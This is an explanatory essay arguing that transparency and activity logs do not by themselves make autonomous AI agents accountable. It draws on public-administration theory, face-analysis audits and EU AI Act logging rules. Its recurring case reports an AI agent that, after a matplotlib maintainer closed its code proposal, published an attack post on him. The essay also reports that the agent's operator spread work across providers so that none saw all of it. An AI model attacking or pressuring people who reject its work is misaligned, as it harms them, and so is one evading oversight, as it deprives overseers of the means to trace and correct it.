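# Why transparency alone does not make autonomous AI systems accountable

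## What makes one party accountable to another

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, and the other can question it, judge it and bring about consequences. Transparency is the availability of information about conduct, whether or not anyone has to answer for it. Scholars of public administration developed this distinction with ministers, civil servants and public agencies in mind. It now matters for AI agents too, because they can leave very detailed records of what they did, and people can easily mistake those records for accountability.

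### A recorded act and an anonymous operator

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. According to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh places the proposal, the 1,100-word attack and a later apology within a 59-hour stretch, all of it in public view.

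The person who had set the agent running eventually came forward anonymously. They described the technical setup and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh has no logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, so he can only estimate how much the operator directed. He gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted alone, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. A complete log from the operator's machine would make these estimates more certain, but it would not by itself give Shambaugh anyone to question. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents in general: one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant".

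An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. A provider is an organisation that develops and supplies an AI model or system. This case involved several providers, because the operator switched between companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The deployer is whoever puts the system to use, here the anonymous operator. An activity log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs, permissions, times and tool calls, which are the commands it uses to operate other software. An affected person is someone whose interests the agent's action touched, in this case Shambaugh, who never used the agent.

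### Bovens's definition

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

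Giving an account usually involves three stages. When a minister's department has overspent its budget, for example, the minister first gives parliament the figures and the reasons for the overspending. Members of a committee then question the minister, and may challenge whether the figures are complete or whether the spending was proper. Finally, the committee passes judgment by accepting the explanation or condemning the overspending, and condemnation often brings a sanction.

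Bovens also breaks the definition into seven elements, all of which a relationship needs to count as accountability. The following invented case, which builds on a passing example in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), illustrates them. A travel company's booking agent cancels a passenger's seat while changing another customer's trip. The passenger complains, and a transport regulator takes up the matter.

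| Element | In the travel case | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An actor and a forum stand in a relationship | The company answers to the regulator | The company posts a statement addressed to nobody in particular |
| 2. The actor has an obligation | The law requires a reply | The company decides for itself whether to reply |
| 3. It must explain and justify | The company tells how the cancellation came about and argues that it was reasonable to let the agent cancel seats unassisted | A press release praises the agent's success rate |
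| 4. The account concerns its conduct | The company covers the permissions it granted and the checks it left out | The company offers a general introduction to language models |
| 5. The forum can pose questions | The regulator asks why no employee had to confirm a cancellation | The regulator receives a file and has no right to ask for more |
| 6. The forum can pass judgement | The regulator finds that the company failed the passenger | The regulator's mandate ends with collecting replies |
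| 7. The actor may face consequences | The regulator can order compensation or publish its criticism | Nothing can follow, whatever the regulator concludes |

The obligation need not be legal. Bovens allows for informal duties, such as giving press conferences, and even duties that an organisation takes on itself, such as a voluntary audit. He excludes actors that are free to give whatever account they please. The crabby-rathbun operator had that freedom. The anonymous post explained a good deal, but its writer chose what to include, and no particular person or body had a right to it.

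### Why transparency does not qualify

Bovens keeps transparency out of the definition of accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A ministry can publish every contract it signs without anyone reading them, and a reader who finds something wrong may have no standing to demand a reply. Bovens does call open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites for accountability, since a forum cannot question what it knows nothing about.

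Transparency is insufficient for accountability, but it can help. Publication sometimes creates a forum, when a journalist or campaign group starts asking questions about the material. Bovens counts both as possible forums, but he treats whether they provide full accountability as an empirical question, because they often lack any means of judging or sanctioning. Much also depends on what is published, and the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguishes clear transparency from opaque transparency.

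Logs have the same standing as published contracts. For Shi and DiFranzo, a log may be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, note that accounting has always meant both listing the things that matter and telling a story about the list to someone entitled to hear it. An activity log is a list in this sense. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithmic systems, treats any record as a potential support for accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

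One survey suggests that developers of AI agents have paid more attention to monitoring what agents do than to letting people contest it. Of the 63 public documents it examined, 46 of them research papers, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, and only one clearly described a way for a user or an affected person to contest an action. The sample favoured documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not write about, so the figures measure only what is publicly visible.

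Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes everything that steers conduct beforehand, such as orders, budgets and prohibitions. A sandbox, a computing environment that isolates an agent from other systems, is a form of control. It may well prevent more harm than any inquiry would, but it doesn't require anyone to explain or justify what happened, or settle who must answer when it fails. Accountability comes after the fact, although Bovens adds that actors who expect to be judged badly tend to change their plans.

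### Whether sanctions belong in the definition

In 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability, the duty to inform others about what one does and give reasons for it, and enforcement, the capacity to punish wrongdoing. Under his definition, which Bovens and colleagues reproduce, A is accountable to B only if A must inform B, justify its actions and decisions, and "suffer punishment in the case of eventual misconduct".

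Answers and consequences can each occur without the other. A company may reply fully to every question from an advisory panel that has no power to act on the replies. The reverse happened on a small scale in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went inactive, but the operator had still not answered for the attack.

Scholars disagree about whether answerability alone counts as accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, while others require only that the forum also pass judgement. Bovens agrees with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. He stresses that the forum need not actually impose them. Without that possibility, he thinks, an actor merely provides information without commitment.

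Another political scientist, Staffan Lindberg, takes a position in between. In *Mapping accountability* (2013), he agrees that some sanction is necessary, because officials who risk nothing by staying silent will disclose only as much as they like and so in effect hold themselves to account. But he requires a sanction only for failing to provide information or justify their conduct. In his view, a power to punish the conduct itself gives the forum more leverage but isn't part of the core concept.

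If a law fined companies for failing to hand over and explain an agent's logs, but not for anything the agent did, those companies would be accountable under Lindberg's definition but not under Schedler's. Lindberg's argument shows that a duty to answer must be enforceable, but not that enforcing it is enough to affect behaviour. A company could comply with every request, give poor reasons and carry on as before. If accountability is supposed to change what actors do next, Schedler's wider requirement is more convincing.

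Bovens writes that the actor may face "consequences". He chose this looser term over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind. An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies. In many countries the office cannot impose formal sanctions but can still be very effective in getting a wrong put right, so a definition that required sanctions would exclude it. The word "sanctions" also suggests fault-finding, while forums often approve of what they examine and sometimes reward it. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. They need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman or an audit office may expose waste, after which parliament presses the minister and the minister presses the heads of the agency.

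Lindberg uses the same office to support his narrower view. He observes that ombudsmen typically cannot punish a decision but can go to court against an agency that refuses to explain one. Both descriptions can be true of a single ombudsman. The disagreement is over whether the redress that follows a finding is part of accountability or a welcome addition to it.

The looser word risks making almost anyone who attracts attention seem accountable, if bad publicity counts as a consequence. This risk is limited because the other six elements must still be present, and because publicity only hurts people whom the public can identify. Readers online condemned the matplotlib attack, but they did not know the operator's usual name and so could not damage the reputation attached to it.

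### A virtue and a mechanism

Some of the confusion between transparency and accountability comes from ordinary usage. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes two senses of "accountability". As a virtue, accountability is a good quality in an official or organisation, close to openness, fairness and a sense of responsibility. People mean this when they say that a company ought to be "more accountable". As a mechanism, it is the arrangement between actor and forum. Researchers studying the virtue ask how well an organisation behaves, while those studying the mechanism ask whether anyone can call it to account, however it behaves.

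The first sense is common in politics. Between 2001 and 2006, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year US Congress had "accountability" in their titles, but the word hardly appeared again in most of them. The Syria Accountability Act of 2003 was meant to change Syria's conduct and set up no procedure for giving accounts.

Transparency is part of accountability as a virtue. The charity One World Trust, which rates large international organisations, measures accountability by transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. By that standard, a company that publishes its agents' logs has become more accountable and can honestly say so, though it may still owe no one an answer. The claim that transparency is not accountability is therefore true of accountability as a mechanism, in which one party owes another an answer, but at best half true of accountability as a virtue.

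Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds that hardly any two writers on the subject use the term in the same way, and that some apply it to the people who build AI systems and others to the systems themselves. He borrows an example from research on the World Bank, which is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its projects affect. The Bank's defenders and critics can both be right, because they have different relationships in mind. Similarly, a company can closely monitor an AI agent it runs while a stranger whose booking the agent cancels has no one to turn to. Lechterman proposes specifying who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard.

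### Lindberg's objection to the vocabulary

Lindberg thinks Bovens and his colleagues in Utrecht have produced little beyond new terms. Political science had long understood accountability as a relation between a principal, who delegates power, and an agent, who receives it and must answer for its use. Lindberg writes that speaking of actors and forums instead is "reinventing the wheel and giving it a new name", and he thinks it makes accountability harder to distinguish from other limits on power.

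Lindberg sets five conditions for accountability: an agent who must give an account, an area of responsibility that the account covers, a principal to whom the agent owes it, the principal's right to demand information and justification, and the principal's right to sanction the agent for not providing them. These look very similar to Bovens's seven elements. Lindberg is largely right on the question of novelty, since Bovens and colleagues treat "actor and forum" and "agent and principal" as alternative names for the two sides, and estimate that about 40 per cent of recent papers on accountability use definitions compatible with one shared minimum.

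The choice between "forum" and "principal" still matters when the party asking the questions never delegated anything. Bovens notes that courts and professional associations are forums without being principals of those who appear before them. Lindberg can accommodate courts, and he lists legal accountability among his types. But his timeline of accountability begins when the principal hands decision-making power to the agent, and a court has handed no power to the company it is trying. The passenger whose seat was cancelled didn't delegate anything either. The principal-agent vocabulary fits the customer who asked for the change, but it fits poorly when the injured person is a stranger, and AI agents that act across many people's affairs will injure many strangers. It is also confusing in a discussion of AI agents, where "agent" already refers to the AI system.

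*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, prefers Bovens's approach for its precision, because it requires anyone using it to specify to whom an actor is accountable, on what grounds, against which standards and with what consequences. However, standards are not among Bovens's seven elements, although a forum can hardly judge without them. *LAAF* lists them as a separate element, and Lindberg insists that accountability is impossible without criteria for acceptable behaviour. For AI agents, this gap seems more serious than a matter of vocabulary. Lechterman argues that accountability can check whether someone has complied with a standard but cannot supply the standard, and the standards for much of what agents do are still in dispute.

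### Kun's restatement for AI

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), by Andrew Kun, an engineering researcher at the University of New Hampshire, condenses this literature into a test for AI. For an AI to be accountable, a forum must be able to request information about what it did, discuss that information, and impose a sanction. Kun's model is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which the English barons elected twenty-five of their number to monitor the king. Any four of them could bring him a grievance and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter with all their might. Whether accountability requires sanctions is disputed, but Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He allows sanctions for the conduct itself as well as for a refusal to explain it, which goes further than the view he attributes to Lindberg in a note.

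Kun sometimes writes as though the AI itself were the party held to account. In his fuller statement, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. Only the fuller version works, because a chatbot can produce a reply to almost any question about its own behaviour but cannot pay compensation. Kun also adds a final step that Bovens leaves implicit, in which the judgement leads to changes in the AI.

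Discussion is the part most often missing, even in the case that Kun presents as accountability done well. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. They requested and received information, and judged that the company had kept its commitments on fairness. Had they found any faults, the company would have had 30 days to correct them before publication, which was the only sanction. According to Kun, the audit skipped the debate between forum and actor.

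The matplotlib case is worse on all three counts. Shambaugh got only the information the operator chose to release. He could reach the operator, at least to ask for a shutdown, but nobody could make the operator discuss the six days in which the agent kept running. Nobody could impose a sanction either, because the operator was anonymous.

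## How disclosure is supposed to lead to accountability

Shambaugh made the attack on him public and readers condemned it, but nobody could make the operator answer for it. Advocates of transparency usually assume that once outsiders can see what an organisation does, somebody will make it do better. The American lawyer Louis Brandeis gave this idea its best-known form in 1913, when he repeated the saying that sunlight is the best of disinfectants.

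The assumption has five steps:

1. An organisation releases information about its conduct.
2. Someone outside the organisation notices it.
3. That person understands the information and cares enough to act on it.
4. A body with power over the organisation takes the matter up.
5. The organisation changes its conduct.

In the invented travel case, the company would publish its booking agent's logs. A journalist would find the cancelled seat in them and work out that no employee had approved the cancellation. The regulator would read the article and open an inquiry, and the company would start requiring staff to confirm cancellations. In *Rethinking 'What Counts' As Accountability* (2023), Jonathan Fox looks for missing links in this chain.

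### Where the chain breaks

Companies often disclose very little. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, most do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks well in private from one that does not manage them at all. Companies also have little reason to be the first to disclose risks, because disclosure earns them little credit and may attract criticism.

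Companies that use AI systems seem to disclose less than those that build them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in securities filings. Companies that had provided the AI system had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 24 per cent for companies that had only deployed it. Outside audits do not reliably supply the missing information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods.

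Published information may also go unnoticed. *Does Transparency Reach Citizens?* (2025) used a large European survey and found that the extent of a country's accountability mechanisms did not predict how transparent people thought their government was. This is only weak evidence against the idea that disclosure leads to accountability, because a few journalists and specialists can make good use of documents that most citizens never hear about.

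Readers must then be able to understand what they find. The British government required English councils to publish every transaction over £500, along with senior salaries and some performance data. It also abolished the Audit Commission, which had overseen a detailed system for assessing councils' performance. According to U4's *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, an evidence review from an anti-corruption research centre, residents received gigabytes of raw data without professional auditors to help interpret it, and much of the public could not understand it. *Transparent to whom?* applies the same reasoning to algorithms and concludes that nobody can hold them accountable without a critical audience. That audience must also care about what it learns, because a reader may understand that an agent cancelled a stranger's seat and still think it is none of their business.

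Even an informed and angry audience may have no power. In *Accountability Keywords* (2022), Fox describes governments that set up large citizen oversight programmes that lacked the leverage to change public services. Disclosure can work better when the audience includes officials who can act. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites open deforestation data, which journalists, campaign groups and prosecutors use to check official claims. The data have informed enforcement since 2004.

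Finally, organisations may carry on as before. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined what followed 1,060 publicly reported AI incidents in *What Comes After Harm?* Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of incidents. Only 15 per cent led to any remedy, 6 per cent to compensation, and 4 per cent to the withdrawal of a product or feature. Some kind of reform followed in 28 per cent. A language model did most of the classification and matched human coders on 87 per cent of actions. The incidents came mainly from news reports, which miss private settlements and unannounced fixes. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the rates of statements and compensation.

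Incidents rarely change what companies disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* identified 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not disclosed, and the company later added that risk to its filings in only 99 of them. Tesla was more forthcoming than most when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash.

### Fox's distinctions

*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) found less evidence than one might expect that transparency leads to accountability. Fox argued that whether it does depends on the kind of transparency and the kind of accountability.

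Transparency is opaque when an organisation publishes information that does not reveal how it makes decisions or what results from them. It is also opaque when the information is public only in name or turns out to be unreliable. Clear transparency gives people reliable information about an institution's performance, including who is responsible for what and where the money goes. Independent evaluations and ombudsmen's reports can provide this information.

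Accountability is soft when an institution must justify its decisions, and hard when it may also face sanctions or have to compensate someone. Transparency and accountability overlap in answerability, the duty to answer questions about one's conduct. This duty is a form of soft accountability, and the answers make the institution's conduct clearer to outsiders. To answer, the institution may have to investigate and produce information that nobody had before.

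| What the institution or its overseers can do | Kind of transparency | Kind of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information or give access to it | Opaque | None |
| Investigate conduct and produce answers | Clear | Soft |
| Impose sanctions, compensate or put things right | More than transparency | Hard |

Fox argues that an organisation can publish information without answering for its conduct, and can answer for its conduct without facing sanctions. Only hard accountability, which includes the possibility of sanctions, meets Bovens's definition. An organisation that offers transparency when its critics ask for accountability gives them useful information but can still ignore what they find.

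The quality of the information also matters. Under the US toxic-release inventory, industrial facilities report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell considerably in the years that followed, which suggests that disclosure changes conduct. But the reported figures alone cannot establish how much cleaner the air became, because facilities supply their own figures and often estimate releases instead of measuring them.

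In Fox's example of US farm subsidies, payments to large agribusinesses increased even after information about them became easier to access. The data were already nominally public, but a watchdog had to invest heavily to make them accessible. Its work received a lot of press attention, so people noticed and could understand what the government was paying.

U4 offers some counterexamples. In Bangladesh, about 25 million pupils had no textbooks when the 2001 school year began, because the country's only supplier missed its delivery date. The local branch of Transparency International investigated, and the government then sued the institutions responsible. In Switzerland, journalists obtained documents showing that the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs had awarded more than 40 contracts without public bidding, and a manager resigned.

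These cases show that disclosure can lead to sanctions, and they fit Fox's argument that other public bodies and civil society must intervene, because they did. Investigators in Bangladesh produced new information and a government took it to court. The Swiss journalists needed a federal commissioner to grant them access. In a second Swiss scandal, over a failed computer project for the tax authorities, the finance minister suspended the person in charge and opened an investigation, and the demand for more openness about public contracts came only afterwards.

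### Hood's three pictures

In 2010 the political scientist Christopher Hood described three views of how transparency relates to accountability. In one, they are Siamese twins, which cannot be separated. U4 connects this view with an egalitarian outlook, in which officials answer to the whole community and openness is a right, as in the town meetings of colonial New England. In another, they are matching parts, which are different but produce good government when they work together. This view suits a hierarchical outlook, in which officials answer to their superiors and information goes to those who need it for their work.

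In the third picture, transparency and accountability are an awkward couple and can get in each other's way. A field experiment in Vietnam's parliament, which U4 also describes, found that the more exposure delegates received online, the more they conformed. A closed session had given them some freedom to criticise the country's leaders, and publicity made it riskier to use that freedom. Delegates who are afraid to ask difficult questions do a poor job of holding a government to account.

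Disclosure often fails to lead to accountability, which counts against the picture of the two as inseparable Siamese twins. Which of the other two pictures fits depends on whether transparency adds to existing oversight or replaces it. The British government replaced the Audit Commission's performance assessments of councils with published data, so residents gained information but the councils lost a professional examiner. If the government had kept the assessments, the data might have helped the commission's staff, making transparency a matching part to accountability.

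### The limits of seeing into a system

The chain also assumes that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018) give ten reasons to doubt this in *Seeing without knowing*.

Publicity achieves little against those powerful enough to withstand it, and Ananny and Crawford think that data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far been powerful enough. Transparency can expose vulnerable people to intimidation. It leaves individuals to find and interpret information themselves, and it does not necessarily make them trust the organisation that provides it. Professionals may also limit what they reveal to protect their exclusive expertise.

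Disclosure can be a way of hiding things. An organisation that has to share its records may print them all out, so that anyone looking for the incriminating page must search hundreds of reams of paper. There are also options between complete secrecy and total openness, though debates about transparency tend to present only those two. Edward Snowden, for example, gave journalists secret files on American and British surveillance and left them to decide what the public needed to know.

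The remaining limits come from the systems themselves. People can see the parts of a system without understanding how it behaves, which may require experimenting with it. Some systems are too complex for even their makers to explain. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but could not say exactly where the problem was. Systems also change over time, so even the full code and training data would describe a system at only one moment.

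Better rules could deal with some of these problems. A law can require a usable summary instead of a mass of documents, and it can protect the private details of vulnerable people. It is harder to see how any disclosure rule could give outsiders an explanation that the engineers themselves do not have. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary, but they recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions around it. This approach fits the study of accountability because, even if nobody can say how the software produced a particular label, a regulator can ask the company why it released software that its engineers could not explain.

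### Whether publicity is enough

Publicity alone may improve conduct. Companies dislike looking bad, so a company that expects exposure may behave better before any forum questions it. If so, the later steps of the chain matter less, and a society could get much of what it wants from accountability just by making conduct visible.

Matthew Johnson's research on workplace safety supports this objection. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces for hazards, began routinely issuing press releases about sites where the penalties for violations exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not make the cutoffs public, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could compare what happened around sites just above the cutoff with what happened around similar sites just below it.

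The press releases reduced violations at other companies within about three miles by 73 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Injuries also fell. By comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48 per cent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

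The neighbouring companies improved without having to explain themselves to anyone, so conduct can improve a great deal without a full accountability relationship. But OSHA's press releases reported the result of such a relationship, in which an inspector had visited the site, identified specific violations and set a penalty. The study is therefore strong evidence for publicising a regulator's findings, but much weaker evidence for publishing records that no regulator has examined.

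The effect also depended on whether workers had enough bargaining power to use the publicity. In Johnson's 2017 draft of the study, employers improved safety substantially in areas where labour unions were strong and showed no improvement where unions were relatively weak. He concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers, such as demands for higher pay or safer conditions.

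### The companies named for biased face analysis

A well-known test of publicity in AI began with Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three services made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

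The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, left the companies' names out of the paper, and gave them time to respond. They published the names in February 2018, and the *New York Times* covered the release. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each service's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

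| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | – |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | – |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which makes coincidence unlikely. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from being named in public. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The companies may also have responded to the private warning, or to learning about a fault they could fix.

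The repeat test also made it possible to check what the companies disclosed about themselves. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured about 17 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. In Fox's terms, IBM's figure was opaque, and independent researchers had to make the matter clear.

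The companies faced pressure from several sources. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once mattered, because none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem. The press spread the results. Shareholders cited the audit in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Some American cities later restricted or banned the technology. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

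Publicity succeeded here without relying on a legal duty for companies to explain themselves. It depended on outsiders who could produce their own evidence and on companies that had reputations and customers to lose. The crabby-rathbun operator had neither a reputation nor customers to lose. The improvement was also narrow. A later US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

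Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies alongside audits by regulators, journalists and others, and found that only some led to the outcomes that accountability calls for, such as product recalls or policy changes. Kun highlights their warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable. He also cites a case with a firmer result, in which the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, the regulator had the legal power to impose a penalty.

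### Reviews of the wider evidence

Research on governments gives some support to the idea that disclosure leads to accountability. Cucciniello, Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017), in *25 Years of Transparency Research*, reviewed 187 studies. *To know is to act?*, a later article, reports that their review found a consistent link between government transparency and corruption, and that a subsequent meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, confirmed it. It adds that even partial compliance with transparency rules can make a difference. The link does not prove that transparency reduces corruption, since honest governments may also be more willing to publish.

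A review for the Transparency and Accountability Initiative found a "very mixed picture" across five sectors. Most of the evidence came from small-scale studies, some of which found that public institutions had become more responsive. Both reviews allow that success may depend on local conditions, and Cucciniello and colleagues call for more systematic research on these conditions. *To know is to act?* singles out people's expectations about sanctions, which may determine whether they become indignant or resigned when corruption is exposed.

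U4 describes a programme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that combined disclosure with public hearings. Auditors checked the accounts of a public employment scheme for rural workers, and officials had to face the findings at the hearings. Some officials returned stolen money there, and the state recovered about a third of the funds that the auditors had identified as misappropriated. The audits also helped contain the theft of wages, but corruption in the purchase of building materials remained significant.

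## What a complete log of an AI agent's actions shows

The auditors in Andhra Pradesh started with the employment scheme's accounts. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is its activity log, which can be far more detailed than any official's paperwork because software can record each step as the agent takes it. With a good log, auditors can answer many factual questions that would otherwise depend on conflicting testimony.

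### What a log contains

If the travel company in the invented case stored everything its booking agent did, the regulator investigating the cancelled seat might find these entries.

| Type of entry | Example | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Input | At 09:14 a customer asks for an earlier flight | What the customer wanted |
| Tool call | At 09:16 the agent sends the airline a command to cancel seat 14C | What the agent did, and when |
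| Tool output | The airline's system confirms the cancellation | Whether the command took effect |
| Permission | The agent's account can cancel any booking made through the company | Whether the company's settings allowed the action |
| Configuration | The model version, instructions and tools in use that morning | Which version of the agent acted |
| Human approval | None | Whether an employee stepped in |

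If an AI agent cancelled a traveller's seat, a complete log of its actions would rule out several other explanations, such as the airline cancelling the seat or an employee pressing the wrong button. Some logs also include the text a model writes while working out what to do, though that text may not be a reliable guide to why the model acted.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) prints the log of an agent that writes group emails for companies. On 20 October 2025, the agent received a request and called a language model, gpt-oss:20b, to write the email. It had a draft by 08:24:37 and asked the person who had started the task to approve it. That person told the agent to change the event date to 31 October, and the agent called the model again. Anyone reading the log can see within a minute which model wrote the draft and who asked for the change.

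### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for overseeing agents in this way. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to increase it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows people or other systems that an AI agent is involved. It might be a watermark on an image or a line of code at the top of a request to another company's software. It can identify a particular agent or only indicate that some agent was involved. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions, goals and safety test results, as well as the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received reports of an agent running a financial scam, it could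 match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Software has to do most of the monitoring because agents act too fast and too often for people to keep up. Monitoring suits clear rules, such as spending limits or bans on certain tools, because the software has to apply them immediately. It can also detect patterns across agents, such as a large number moving money quickly at once, which could overload a system though one agent doing this may be harmless. Monitoring doesn't require storing the data, and some cloud companies screen business customers' use for abuse while promising not to keep logs.

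Activity logs are used after an agent has acted. They can range from brief summaries to a record of everything the agent did, and more than one party can keep them. In the travel case, the company's log would be better for understanding how the agent behaved, and the airline's for understanding what happened to its bookings. If both keep logs, a regulator can also check one against the other.

It is hard to know how long to keep logs. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that a company uses for years to screen, interview and hire staff. Any bias might become apparent only when someone looks at many hires, long after the individual decisions. By then the company may have replaced the agent with another that inherited its memory, so investigators would have to join the two agents' logs.

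Logs also create privacy problems, because a log of an agent that handles someone's email and shopping records much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most users of the data only summaries or records without names, and requiring a strong reason before anyone sees the rest. They acknowledge that people can avoid logging by running downloadable agents on their own computers or by combining several companies' systems, and the crabby-rathbun operator did something similar.

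In Bovens's terms, real-time monitoring is mostly a form of control, while identifiers and logs provide information that a forum might use. None of the three measures requires anyone to answer for what an agent did. Chan and colleagues describe visibility as an aid to accountability and call for more research before the measures become compulsory.

### Logging practice in 2026

The survey of 63 public documents found that developers have adopted logging more readily than ways of contesting what agents do. But the records that software platforms keep by default still have a serious gap. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to test and release software or to run models and agents. None of the platforms recorded a verifiable identity for an agent's full configuration by default.

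The configuration matters because an agent's behaviour depends on much more than its code. A company can switch to a newer model, reword the instructions or add a tool without changing the code. A verifiable identity would be a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the configuration, so any change to the configuration would change the string. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 assigned version numbers by default, but a version number is only a label that somebody can attach to a different configuration. Azarang describes one system whose release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row, although all the fingerprints in the same file were correct.

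In the travel case, the log might show that version 12 of the booking agent cancelled the seat. Without a fingerprint, the company might be unable to prove six months later what version 12 consisted of. The regulator then could not be sure that the company had tested the agent that cancelled the seat.

The survey covers only what platforms document and do by default. Some may record more than they describe, and careful customers can add their own logging. Azarang also accepts that an ordinary fingerprint of the code is enough when the model, instructions and tools cannot change separately from it. Even when companies certify their software, outsiders cannot always check the result. Azarang looked at 15 public software projects that had adopted certification tools. Seven published only source code, so there were no finished files to compare with the certificates. Of the seven projects that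 outsiders could check, five had done what they declared.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and systems that form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.
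- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out.
- Article 26 places the same six-month minimum on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must monitor the system, and must suspend its use and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

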